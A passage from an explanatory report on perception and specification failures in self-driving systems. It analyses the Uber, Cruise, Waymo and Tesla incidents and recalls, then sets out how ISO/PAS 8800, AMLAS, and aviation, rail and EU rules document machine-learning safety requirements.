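| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
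| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system reported no sensor failures and tracked the woman until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Her successive positions showed that she was crossing the road, but the software discarded them each time it changed her classification.

An earlier prediction could have prevented the crash. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds without braking. The car could have stopped if the software had predicted the crossing 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first classified the woman as a bicycle. The software predicted the crossing only 1.2 seconds before impact, when there was no longer room to steer around her.

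The software then suppressed braking for one second. ATG had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. When the pause ended, the car began to slow only gradually, because ATG had not designed it to brake at full strength to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. ATG had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

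The changing classes were output insufficiencies of the perception component. They look like a performance insufficiency, since nobody wanted the software to call a woman a vehicle, but a person pushing a bicycle is close to the border between two classes. Outsiders would need ATG's annotation guidelines to know whether the network departed from its labels or followed unclear ones.

Discarding an object's earlier positions was a different kind of defect. Engineers designed the system to do this, so it was an ordinary systematic fault that would have existed even if the perception software had been written by hand rather than trained.

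The missing goal for people crossing outside crosswalks is a clear specification insufficiency. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". ATG knew that such pedestrians existed, because it trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests. The full report is slightly milder, because the software could predict a crossing from a person's movement if it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian. The gap was therefore most dangerous when the classification was unstable.

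After the crash, ATG made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and account for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. ATG also removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking even when a crash was unavoidable. In ATG's own simulation of the accident, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. But it also classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away, so the simulation doesn't show which changes would have been enough.

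The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and ATG's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. These findings are consistent with a fault in the software, because the NTSB considered everything that could have prevented the death, and an attentive operator probably could have.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about six metres, causing severe injuries.

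Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided, and that the errors came afterwards.

In its recall filing, Cruise explained that its cars chose their response to a collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases they pulled over out of traffic, and in others they stayed put. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over. Pulling over makes sense after another car has scraped the taxi's door, but not when a person is under the taxi.

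Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes other errors that Exponent found. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera from the impact until the taxi came to its final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track her. It also failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. Exponent found no problems with the sensors.

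The evidence for a perception failure is strong here, because the software misidentified the type of collision and the lane, and failed to recognize that a person was under the car. But the design also allowed the taxi to move again based on that information. A requirement to stay stopped after any collision when a person was nearby, unless the software had confirmed that nobody was under the car, might have prevented the dragging despite all three errors. It would also cause some cars to block traffic after harmless collisions.

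Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. According to Krisher (2023), the updated software would keep them stationary in similar cases. This remedy changes the response to a collision, which suggests Cruise considered the old response wrong. It does not rule out a perception defect, because keeping a car stationary is probably quicker than training it to recognise a person from a pair of legs. Cruise's filing describes the triggering condition as a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The public record does not show whether engineers left that case out of the requirements or included it and built software that failed to recognise it.

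California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The department said it did so partly because Cruise had not told it about the dragging when they met the day after the accident.

### Waymo and the utility pole, 2024

On 21 May 2024, an empty taxi run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles in June. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

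1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. No other object nearby would have made the car keep its distance.

The car must have detected the pole, because the software gave it a damage score. Waymo does not define this score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that a car can drive through a plastic bag but not a concrete block. If so, the perception component misjudged the pole's importance. Mislabelled training data, a class that grouped poles with flimsy objects or a badly chosen threshold could each have caused this. Waymo has not disclosed whether a neural network computes the score, and it listed the cause as "NR" (not reported).

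The evidence about the map is clearer. Waymo changed it to include hard edges near poles so that it "meets Waymo specifications". Waymo evidently had a written requirement that the map did not meet. This is an ordinary systematic fault, which engineers can find by comparing a product with its written requirements. The remedy also included a software update to improve the car's response to poles. That could mean that the software now gives poles a better score, or that the planner keeps away from them whatever their score.

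Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, and it gave the same figure in its later recalls over school buses and freeway construction. One would expect this of a systematic fault in shared software. When a recall is for a part that wears out or was badly made, often only some of the recalled vehicles have the defect.

### Waymo and school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and explained how the error happened in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

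The cars also had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other "priority vehicles". While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. The feature was not new, but it first caused this behaviour with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions.

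Perception seems to have worked in these cases, at least to the extent that the cars began to stop for the buses. The defect was a conflict between two sensible requirements, to wait for a school bus and not to obstruct it, and an update to a different part of the software exposed it. The new predictions may also have been wrong, for example by treating a bus as ready to leave when it was not, but the fix Waymo describes changes the priorities, so that keeping out of a vehicle's way no longer ranks above staying still for a school bus. This is good evidence of a specification insufficiency outside the perception component.

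Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions. But in November 2026 the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a recall query to review whether the recall remedy was adequate. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update.

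Most of the incidents could have come after the update even if it made them much rarer, because the cars had run the faulty release widely for only about two months before Waymo finished updating them, whereas almost a year passed between the update and the query. Bot Mutiny (2026) reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. But incidents did continue, so either the update did not fully resolve the conflict or there is another cause, such as failing to notice a stop arm. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the cause, and opening it is not a finding against Waymo.

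### Waymo on flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo's 2026 recalls are harder to classify. In May, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars on faster roads that might "slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that was potentially too flooded to drive through. The defect could be in planning or perception. Detection came first, which suggests planning, but the word "potentially" leaves open how well the cars could judge the water. If the software couldn't distinguish a shallow puddle from a deep flood, slowing down may have been a compromise between the two. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten its weather limits and update its maps while it developed a permanent one. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) in this way reduces the danger whichever component is at fault, so it is weak evidence about the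 cause.

The next recall concerned freeway construction zones. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

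That "and/or" covers both a planning defect and a perception defect. The Phoenix incidents point to perception, because Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, Waymo names both possible causes but does not say which applied to each of the seven cars. The remedy addresses both. The updated software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it plans around scheduled closures and enabled more remote assistance. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

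The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) describes a software update that Waymo made on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off lanes. The next day, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

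California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. At the end of the month it was still working on a remedy and keeping the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

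The problem's return shows that the June remedy was insufficient, but not which part of it fell short. Waymo's engineers are better placed than outsiders to find out, because they could replay a recorded incident in simulation and give the planning software the true positions of all the cones. If the simulated car stayed out of the closed lane, the original problem was probably in perception. If it still drove in, planning was at fault, whatever perception had detected. Both could be defective, and then correcting only one might change nothing.

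A second recall, filed the same day, concerned intersections where police officers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Better recognition of hand signals might not have helped, because the car's cameras could not detect the officer while he or she was hidden. A specification for such a car has to state how long an instruction remains valid after the person who gave it disappears from view. The Tempe car had a related weakness, because it discarded information it had already collected about the woman.

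### Tesla in glare and fog

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision. The agency acted after reports of four crashes in conditions that impair cameras, such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The evaluation was meant to examine whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

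Under ISO 21448, glare would be a triggering condition. Information lost when a camera receives only white pixels can't be recovered, so the intended behaviour is to detect that the image is inadequate and then slow down or alert the driver in time. A crash in glare could result from software that failed to detect the poor image, from a missing or weak requirement about what to do next, or from a driver who ignored a warning. An investigation into four crashes does not in itself establish any of these causes.

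### What a low crash rate can hide

Waymo's recalls need to be seen alongside its overall safety record. Rivers cites a figure from the company, which says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

This figure is relevant to whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars makes the roads safer overall. It is much less useful for assessing a particular gap, because rare situations have little effect on an overall crash rate.

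If the human rate of serious crashes is set at 1, a 95% reduction puts Waymo's at 0.05. If the cars drove one kilometre in 10,000 near a certain kind of roadworks, and their crash rate there were 100 times the human average, those kilometres would contribute 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 to the overall rate. Removing that defect would lower the overall rate to 0.04, improving the reduction from 95% to only 96%, but it would make a much larger difference to the safety of people working at the roadside.

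Waymo's closed-lane incidents and 12 school bus citations involved no collisions, so crash counts don't include them. They still matter, because when a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, it is usually only because no child happened to be crossing.

Older driving data may also come from different software. The school bus behaviour first appeared with the August 2025 release, so it could not have been found in any driving before then. Driving from before Waymo's June 2026 freeway update cannot be used to judge how well the updated software handled closed lanes that October. Frequent updates therefore reduce how much of a company's accumulated distance applies to the version now on the road.

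For a particular gap, a more useful measure is the number of failures per encounter, such as the share of closed lanes that the cars entered or of stopped school buses that they passed. Engineers can compare this with human drivers' rate. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall. But someone has to identify the situation before engineers can measure the rate, and Waymo's engineers found the school bus problem only after they noticed its cars passing buses more often.

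## How specifications and their known gaps are documented

Recall filings reveal little about what a company required of its perception component, because those requirements are in internal documents. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows what such documents can contain. It works through the records that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for, using a network that detects road signs for a self-driving car. Hawkins researches safety at the University of York, and BSI, the British standards body, published the example. It covers a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times.

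### From a missed stop sign to 95% of frames

The hazard is that the car fails to notice a stop sign and drives into the junction. Hawkins describes four steps from there to a requirement on the network:

1. Safety engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. From the number of stop signs it will meet in that distance, they work out the acceptable probability of missing any one of them.
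3. The camera records many frames of each sign, so the system's architect specifies how many detections the decision software needs before it acts.
4. From the car's top speed and worst-case braking, they calculate how far from the sign the detections must come.

The result is three safety requirements (SR):

- **SR1:** The component must detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
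- **SR2:** Where there is no stop sign, the component must not report one, with a probability above 99% per frame.
- **SR3:** The detected position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

The example gives neither the permitted number of misses nor the calculation that leads to 95%, so readers cannot check that step.

SR2 allows more false alarms than it seems to. At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 1% means a false stop sign about every three seconds. The decision software can ignore false detections in scattered single frames, but not a red advertising board that the network mistakes for a stop sign in every frame.

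SR1 has the same weakness, with worse consequences. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs and records 100 frames of each:

| Detector | Frames with a correct detection | Signs never detected |
|---|---|---|
| A misses five frames of every sign | 9,500 of 10,000 | 0 |
| B misses every frame of five signs | 9,500 of 10,000 | 5 |

Both detectors meet SR1, but B misses one sign in twenty in every frame. Real detectors fall between the two, because a network that misses a faded sign in one frame will often miss it in the next.

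Counting frames also gives more weight to road signs when the car approaches them slowly. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in less than six seconds. In a queue, it may take a minute to cover the same distance and record ten times as many frames. Good results in queues can therefore hide misses at higher speeds, where a miss is more dangerous.

A requirement on whole signs avoids both problems. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives one for a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a no-entry sign. The software examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety analysis allows it to miss the sign in one taxi operation in 5,000. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least seven misses is

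sum over *i* from 7 to 12 of (12 choose *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*)

This reaches the limit when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the formula gives about one failure in 20,000.

Pai defends the assumption of independence, but the rate of unconfirmed signs depends heavily on it. Suppose the network never detects one sign in 1,000 and randomly misses 9.9% of the images of all other signs. It still misses about 10% of images overall, but it fails to confirm about one sign in 950, more than five times the limit. Pai keeps the requirement on whole signs alongside the one on single images, so a test using complete approaches to signs could reveal the problem. In the stop sign example, however, all the requirements on the network concern frames or positions.

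### What an average precision of 0.90 leaves open

People who train a network need requirements they can measure on a test set. Hawkins therefore combines safety requirements SR1, SR2 and SR3 into one machine learning requirement, MLR1, which sets a minimum mAP of 0.90 for detecting stop signs. A detector can reach 0.90 and still violate any of the three, even though the score reflects missed signs, false detections and location accuracy.

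In a test with 100 stop signs, a detector finds 90 before making any false detection and never finds the other ten. Its average precision is 90/100, or 0.90, but it has detected only 90% of the signs instead of the 95% that SR1 requires.

For SR2, the relevant property of average precision is that false detections lower the score only if they have higher confidence than some correct detection. A detector could rank a thousand false stop signs below all the real ones and still score 1.0. If its developers then set the confidence threshold too low, the car would detect many stop signs that don't exist.

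SR3 is expressed in metres on the road, while mAP uses IoU, the overlap of boxes in the image. If the software estimates distance from the height of the box, a box that is 10% too short still has an IoU of 0.9, but it makes a sign 80 metres away seem 8.9 metres farther. Estimating that distance to within 1.2 metres would require the box height to be correct to about 1.5%, which is a quarter of a pixel for a sign 75 centimetres tall and a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. The car would need another source for the position, such as a map.

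Hawkins recognises that developers have to justify the IoU threshold, and says they must do so by calculating distances from the images and showing that any box with too low an IoU for MLR1 is also too far off for SR3. For safety, every box that passes the IoU test must be accurate, but this method would show only that every accurate box passes. The box at 80 metres, for example, passes but is 8.9 metres off. Developers should instead show that any box more than 1.2 metres off fails the IoU test, although even that would justify the threshold only for SR3. It would be simpler to set separate limits for misses, false alarms and position, measured at the confidence threshold that the car uses, and keep mAP for comparing networks.

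A second machine learning requirement, MLR2, extends the 0.90 threshold to listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. It does not specify whether the network must reach 0.90 in every condition or on average across them. An average would let good results in dry weather make up for bad ones in fog.

### Requirements on the data

Hawkins next derives data requirements (DR) from MLR1 and MLR2 and describes how the developers deal with each one:

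| Data requirement | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the car's camera | use a different camera with comparable characteristics and the same resolution |
| DR2: all signs in the images exist on British roads | collect images in Germany and remove signs that Britain does not use |
| DR3: each box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | train the annotators and check random samples |
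| DR4: equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations | merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and leave out surplus speed limit signs |
| DR5: images of every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | add synthetic fog, glare and rain |

Some of these measures leave requirements unmet. Removing German signs satisfies DR2 but does not supply the British signs that Germany lacks, which DR4 requires. Merging the wildlife warnings makes the data appear balanced by changing the list of classes. That is probably harmless, but the network can no longer tell a deer warning from a toad warning, so someone should record the merge as a decision.

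DR5 is hard to meet. The conditions in MLR2 have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 sign classes under every combination would take 74,304 images, and the collection had about 52,000. Some combinations, such as strong sun glare in the dark, cannot occur, but one image per class for each combination is very little to learn from.

### Making design choices reviewable

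ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to give reasons why the AI technology they chose can meet the safety requirements. In the stop sign example, the developers choose a YOLO detector because such detectors have worked in automated driving. They start from the parameters of a network built for an autonomous truck because their vehicle and the truck encounter similar scenes.

This justification is too general to reveal the limits of an architecture. A reviewer would want to know whether a sign 16 pixels tall at 80 metres is still detectable after the network reduces the resolution, and whether the output format has enough boxes for several signs on one pole. To test capacity, the developers could compare a smaller and a larger network on each sign and in each condition. If the larger one is much better at detecting damaged signs, the smaller one probably lacks capacity for them.

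The developers also log each decision with its reason and the improvement it brought. The entries include mix-up, which blends pairs of training images, and a schedule for changing the size of the training steps. Hawkins does not discuss the loss function, so a log that follows this example could leave out the formula that determines which errors matter most. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that a loss can be seen as a partial specification of the intended behaviour, but note that developers may also have to change it just to make training work. A log should distinguish changes meant to specify behaviour from changes that only make training work. Abrecht and colleagues also want evidence about the possible harmful effects of design decisions, which a log of improvements would not contain.

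The developers then train many candidate networks, discard those that fail MLR1 or MLR2 on the internal test data, and select a "Pareto optimal" one. A network is Pareto optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on both misses and false alarms and better on one of them. Usually several networks qualify. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Misses per 1,000 frames | False alarms per 1,000 frames |
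|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | 35 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 9 |

Candidate 3 has more misses and more false alarms than candidate 1, but candidates 1 and 2 are both Pareto optimal. Candidate 1 has 15 fewer misses and five more false alarms than candidate 2, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than a third as bad as a false alarm. Hawkins asks developers to consider how each kind of error affects the vehicle and to record the justification in the log. The relative weight they give the two errors there should match the weight in the loss function, or they should explain why it differs.

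The last record is a list of known insufficiencies and the conditions in which they occur. The perception team passes it to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can add another sensor or restrict where the car drives. In the stop sign example, they might allow the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

For a loss function to be reviewable, the four records would need roughly the following:

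| Record | What it should contain about the loss function |
|---|---|
| Justification of the technology | the full formula with its weights, the safety requirement behind each weight, and the errors that the formula treats as equally bad |
| Development log | the alternatives tried, results for each safety-relevant group, which groups got worse, and whether the weights still had an effect at the end of training |
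| Selection among candidates | the confidence threshold, the misses and false alarms of each candidate, how many false alarms count as much as one miss, and who approved that number |
| Known insufficiencies | the groups and conditions in which the finished network misses its limits, and what the rest of the car must do about them |

A useful log entry could be short. For example, developers might record that they gave signs within 40 metres triple weight because a car needs 32 metres to brake gently from 50 km/h, and that this raised recall for those signs from 96% to 98%, while recall for more distant signs fell from 93% to 91%. A safety engineer could question each of these points without any experience of training networks.

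### Assurance arguments

A separate assurance argument is needed to explain why these records show that the component is safe enough. It sets out the claims, the evidence for them and the assumptions behind them so that others can review it.

Engineers often draw such arguments in goal structuring notation (GSN). A "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a "solution" points to evidence. Further boxes state the context and the assumptions. Part of the stop sign argument could look like this:

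- **Goal:** the component detects stop signs safely within its operational design domain (ODD)
  - **Strategy:** argue separately for SR1, SR2 and SR3
    - **Goal:** the component meets SR1
      - **Goal:** the network has a mAP of at least 0.90
        - **Solution:** the verification results

The step from mAP to SR1 is invalid, as the detector with 90% recall shows, even though the diagram looks complete. Engineers can mark a link like this one with an assurance claim point, which refers to a separate argument about how much confidence the link deserves. Here they would have to explain why a mAP of 0.90 should guarantee detection in 95% of frames, and they would probably discover the problem while trying.

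The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides templates for these arguments in six stages:

1. define the component's scope and the safety requirements allocated to it
2. turn these into machine learning requirements
3. manage the data
4. train the model
5. verify the model
6. deploy it in the complete system

In Hawkins's example, the argument has five fragments, which roughly match the first five stages of AMLAS. Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to build SMIRK's safety case and found that it gives high-level guidance, so developers have to work out the details for each system.

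The connection between the vehicle and the network is often the hardest detail to document. *The missing link* (2022) observes that published safety cases for perception components lack the argument connecting the system's safety requirements to the component's performance requirements. An earlier paper on AMLAS-style requirements, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, also mentions stop signs and says that translating them into machine learning requirements is challenging and rarely discussed in a traceable way.

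### A checklist of safety concerns

An argument can also be incomplete because nobody thought of a problem. Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen "safety concerns", which are sources of functional insufficiencies in a network, and sort them by where they arise. The last column applies the list to the stop sign example:

| Where they arise | Concerns | Stop sign example |
|---|---|---|
| The open world | nobody can fully specify the ODD; the data do not cover it; it changes over time | new designs of sign may appear after release |
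| Data | test data leak into development; labels are poor; data are biased; training images differ from those in use | the images come from another country and another camera |
| The network and its training | design choices have side effects; confidence is unreliable; small changes alter the output; people cannot understand the network | the log may omit the loss function |
| Evaluation | intention, specification and implementation differ; metrics ignore safety; behaviour in rare cases is unknown | mAP counts a missed sign at 20 metres like one at 80 |

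The grouping helps a company assign each concern to the right team. The list covers problems but not remedies, because one remedy may help with several problems. Combining sensors, for example, helps both when a network is sensitive to small changes and when its confidence is unreliable.

The 2020 version had nine concerns and treated training as a black box. The 2024 revision added a concern about design choices, including the loss function and architecture, and another about mismatches between intention, specification and implementation. A team that worked through the older list could have missed both.

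Even the longer list does not show how well a team has dealt with a concern. The stop sign developers could tick "labels" because they trained their annotators and checked samples, but the example gives no error rate. It also leaves out whether images of the same physical sign can appear in both the training and test data, which would be a leak.

### Tracing requirements for lane centring

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, October 2025) gives a more detailed example. It derives requirements for a network that detects lane markings so that a car can stay in the middle of its lane on a US highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

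The top requirement is that the car stays within a safe area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour. This leads to a limit on the perception system, whose estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. Limiting how long an error may last addresses a weakness of SR1. A detector that loses the markings for half a minute would violate the new limit even if it were right in 95% of all frames.

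They also propose a fixed template for requirements on the component, with fields for the conditions, the quantity measured, its limit, the number of frames, the probability of failure and the confidence in the requirement. To handle changing conditions, they divide the ODD into parts, such as sunny and rainy highways, and give each part its own performance requirements. This avoids the ambiguity in MLR2.

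The final requirements on the network are an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910, a precision above 0.995 and an average squared position error below 0.66 metres. A table links each one to the requirement above it and to the paragraph that justifies the step.

Following these connections reveals some weak steps. Shahbeigi and colleagues use a model of how errors build up over successive frames to calculate a required accuracy of 0.973. They then choose 0.889 as a "practical lower bound", citing other protective measures in the system and test results, but give no figures for either. This allows 11.1% of answers to be wrong instead of 2.7%, about four times as many, yet they still derive the limits on recall and precision from the 2.7%. There is also a problem with the units of the squared error, which should be square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, a typical error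 can be 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres the perception requirement allows.

The paper leaves the full derivations to later work, so there may be better reasons for 0.889 than the ones it gives. But traceability is useful here because it lets readers find the exact step where the stricter number is dropped.

Shahbeigi and colleagues want developers to remove systematic failures rather than rely on probabilities, because such failures can recur with certainty in the same situation. If validation uncovers any reproducible failure, developers must repeat the safety process. Taken literally, this rule would mean repeating the process for almost every network, because every mistake a frozen network makes is reproducible. The rule is more practical if it applies only to sustained failures that could move the car out of its lane.

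### Where tracing and coverage stop

Engineers can trace a requirement to a number such as 0.889, but not into the network. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes two problems that earlier research identified in aviation and that also affect railways.

The first is traceability. In conventional software, a reviewer can point to the lines of code that carry out a requirement, but no one can do the same for the parameters that make a network recognise a person on the track, because everything the network has learned is spread over millions of numbers.

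The second is coverage. Software safety standards require engineers to check how much of the code their tests have run, because a branch that is never run may contain a function nobody asked for. A network's code has hardly any branches and does nearly the same multiplications for every image. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. One picture of an empty road would do so without testing how the network responds to people.

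Thomas and Conrad see "micro-ODDs", which are small, precisely described sets of operating conditions, as a partial solution. Each gets its own requirement, training images and tests, so engineers can at least trace requirements to data and check that they have tested each requirement. Their more speculative suggestion is to use explanation methods to find the parts of a network that contribute to a requirement. They find no generally accepted measure of coverage for the network's structure. They expect safety measures applied to the network alone to achieve only a low level of safety integrity, so most safety-critical uses also need protection elsewhere in the system.

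### What aviation requires

Aviation authorities assign each function a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

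The standard is late. Thomas and Conrad reported that publication was planned for the end of 2024, and Bezzecchi and colleagues later gave the date as mid-2026. According to EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, the standard is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own guidance, now in a second edition published in 2024. In it, EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", meaning planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process. Developers have to document how they produced each version of a model, from the raw data to the finished network. They must also show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer does not make it worse, which would cover losses from compression. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only components below levels A and B that are trained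 on labelled data before use. EASA has also published the results of a two-year research project on practical ways to meet its learning assurance objectives.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. Its first example was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, at design assurance level D, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training procedure and test results. The FAA then approved a method for showing that such a network meets the rules.

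The FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over the finished product. The agency wants evidence about the trained model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Both kinds of evidence are useful for a loss function, because process records explain why developers chose its weights and tests of the trained model show whether those weights had the intended effect.

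### What railways require

Railways had no comparable guidance in 2025. Thomas and Conrad note that the European railway software standard, EN 50716, mentions AI but does not explain how to develop or certify it. EU rules allow three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. No code of practice exists for safety-critical machine learning, and driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected tracks.

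The German research project safe.trAIn therefore used explicit estimates and considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. A "demand" is an occasion when the system has to act, such as when a person is on the track. This target is closer to a limit on missed signs than to SR1's limit on missed frames. A train that detects obstacles in 99% of frames could still fail to react to more than 1% of obstacles.

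Other analyses of driverless trains reached different safety targets, and comparing the system with a human driver does not settle which target is right. A simple assumption of one human error in 1,000 hours leads to demanding targets, but Thomas and Conrad cite research that found drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility.

### What the EU AI Act requires

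The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. This must cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. It would be hard for a developer to provide this information without describing the loss function.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. The high-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The amendment also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Companies that follow official European standards can presume they comply with the corresponding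 rules, but by October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk AI, covering quality management, had appeared.

For most perception components in vehicles, however, these duties do not apply directly. The 2024 Act puts the EU's laws on cars, aircraft and railways in a separate list, Section B of Annex I. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the 2026 amendment moved machinery to the same list, so only a few provisions of the Act apply to machinery directly, and the European Commission has to write the relevant requirements into machinery law. A carmaker's documentation duties will likewise depend mainly on vehicle law. The 2024 Act puts medical devices in Section A, so a maker of high-risk diagnostic software would have to produce the technical documentation under the Act itself.

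### Who writes the safety case

In all these sectors, the developer usually writes the safety case for its own product. Critics object that people who want approval tend to look for evidence that the product is safe rather than unsafe. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that those responsible for its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

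Defenders reply that only the developer knows the design well enough to write the case, and that the case is meant to be challenged by others. Work by independent people can also limit the developer's influence. In the stop sign example, people outside the development team create the verification data. SMIRK's developers went further and had engineers from another company examine the finished network.

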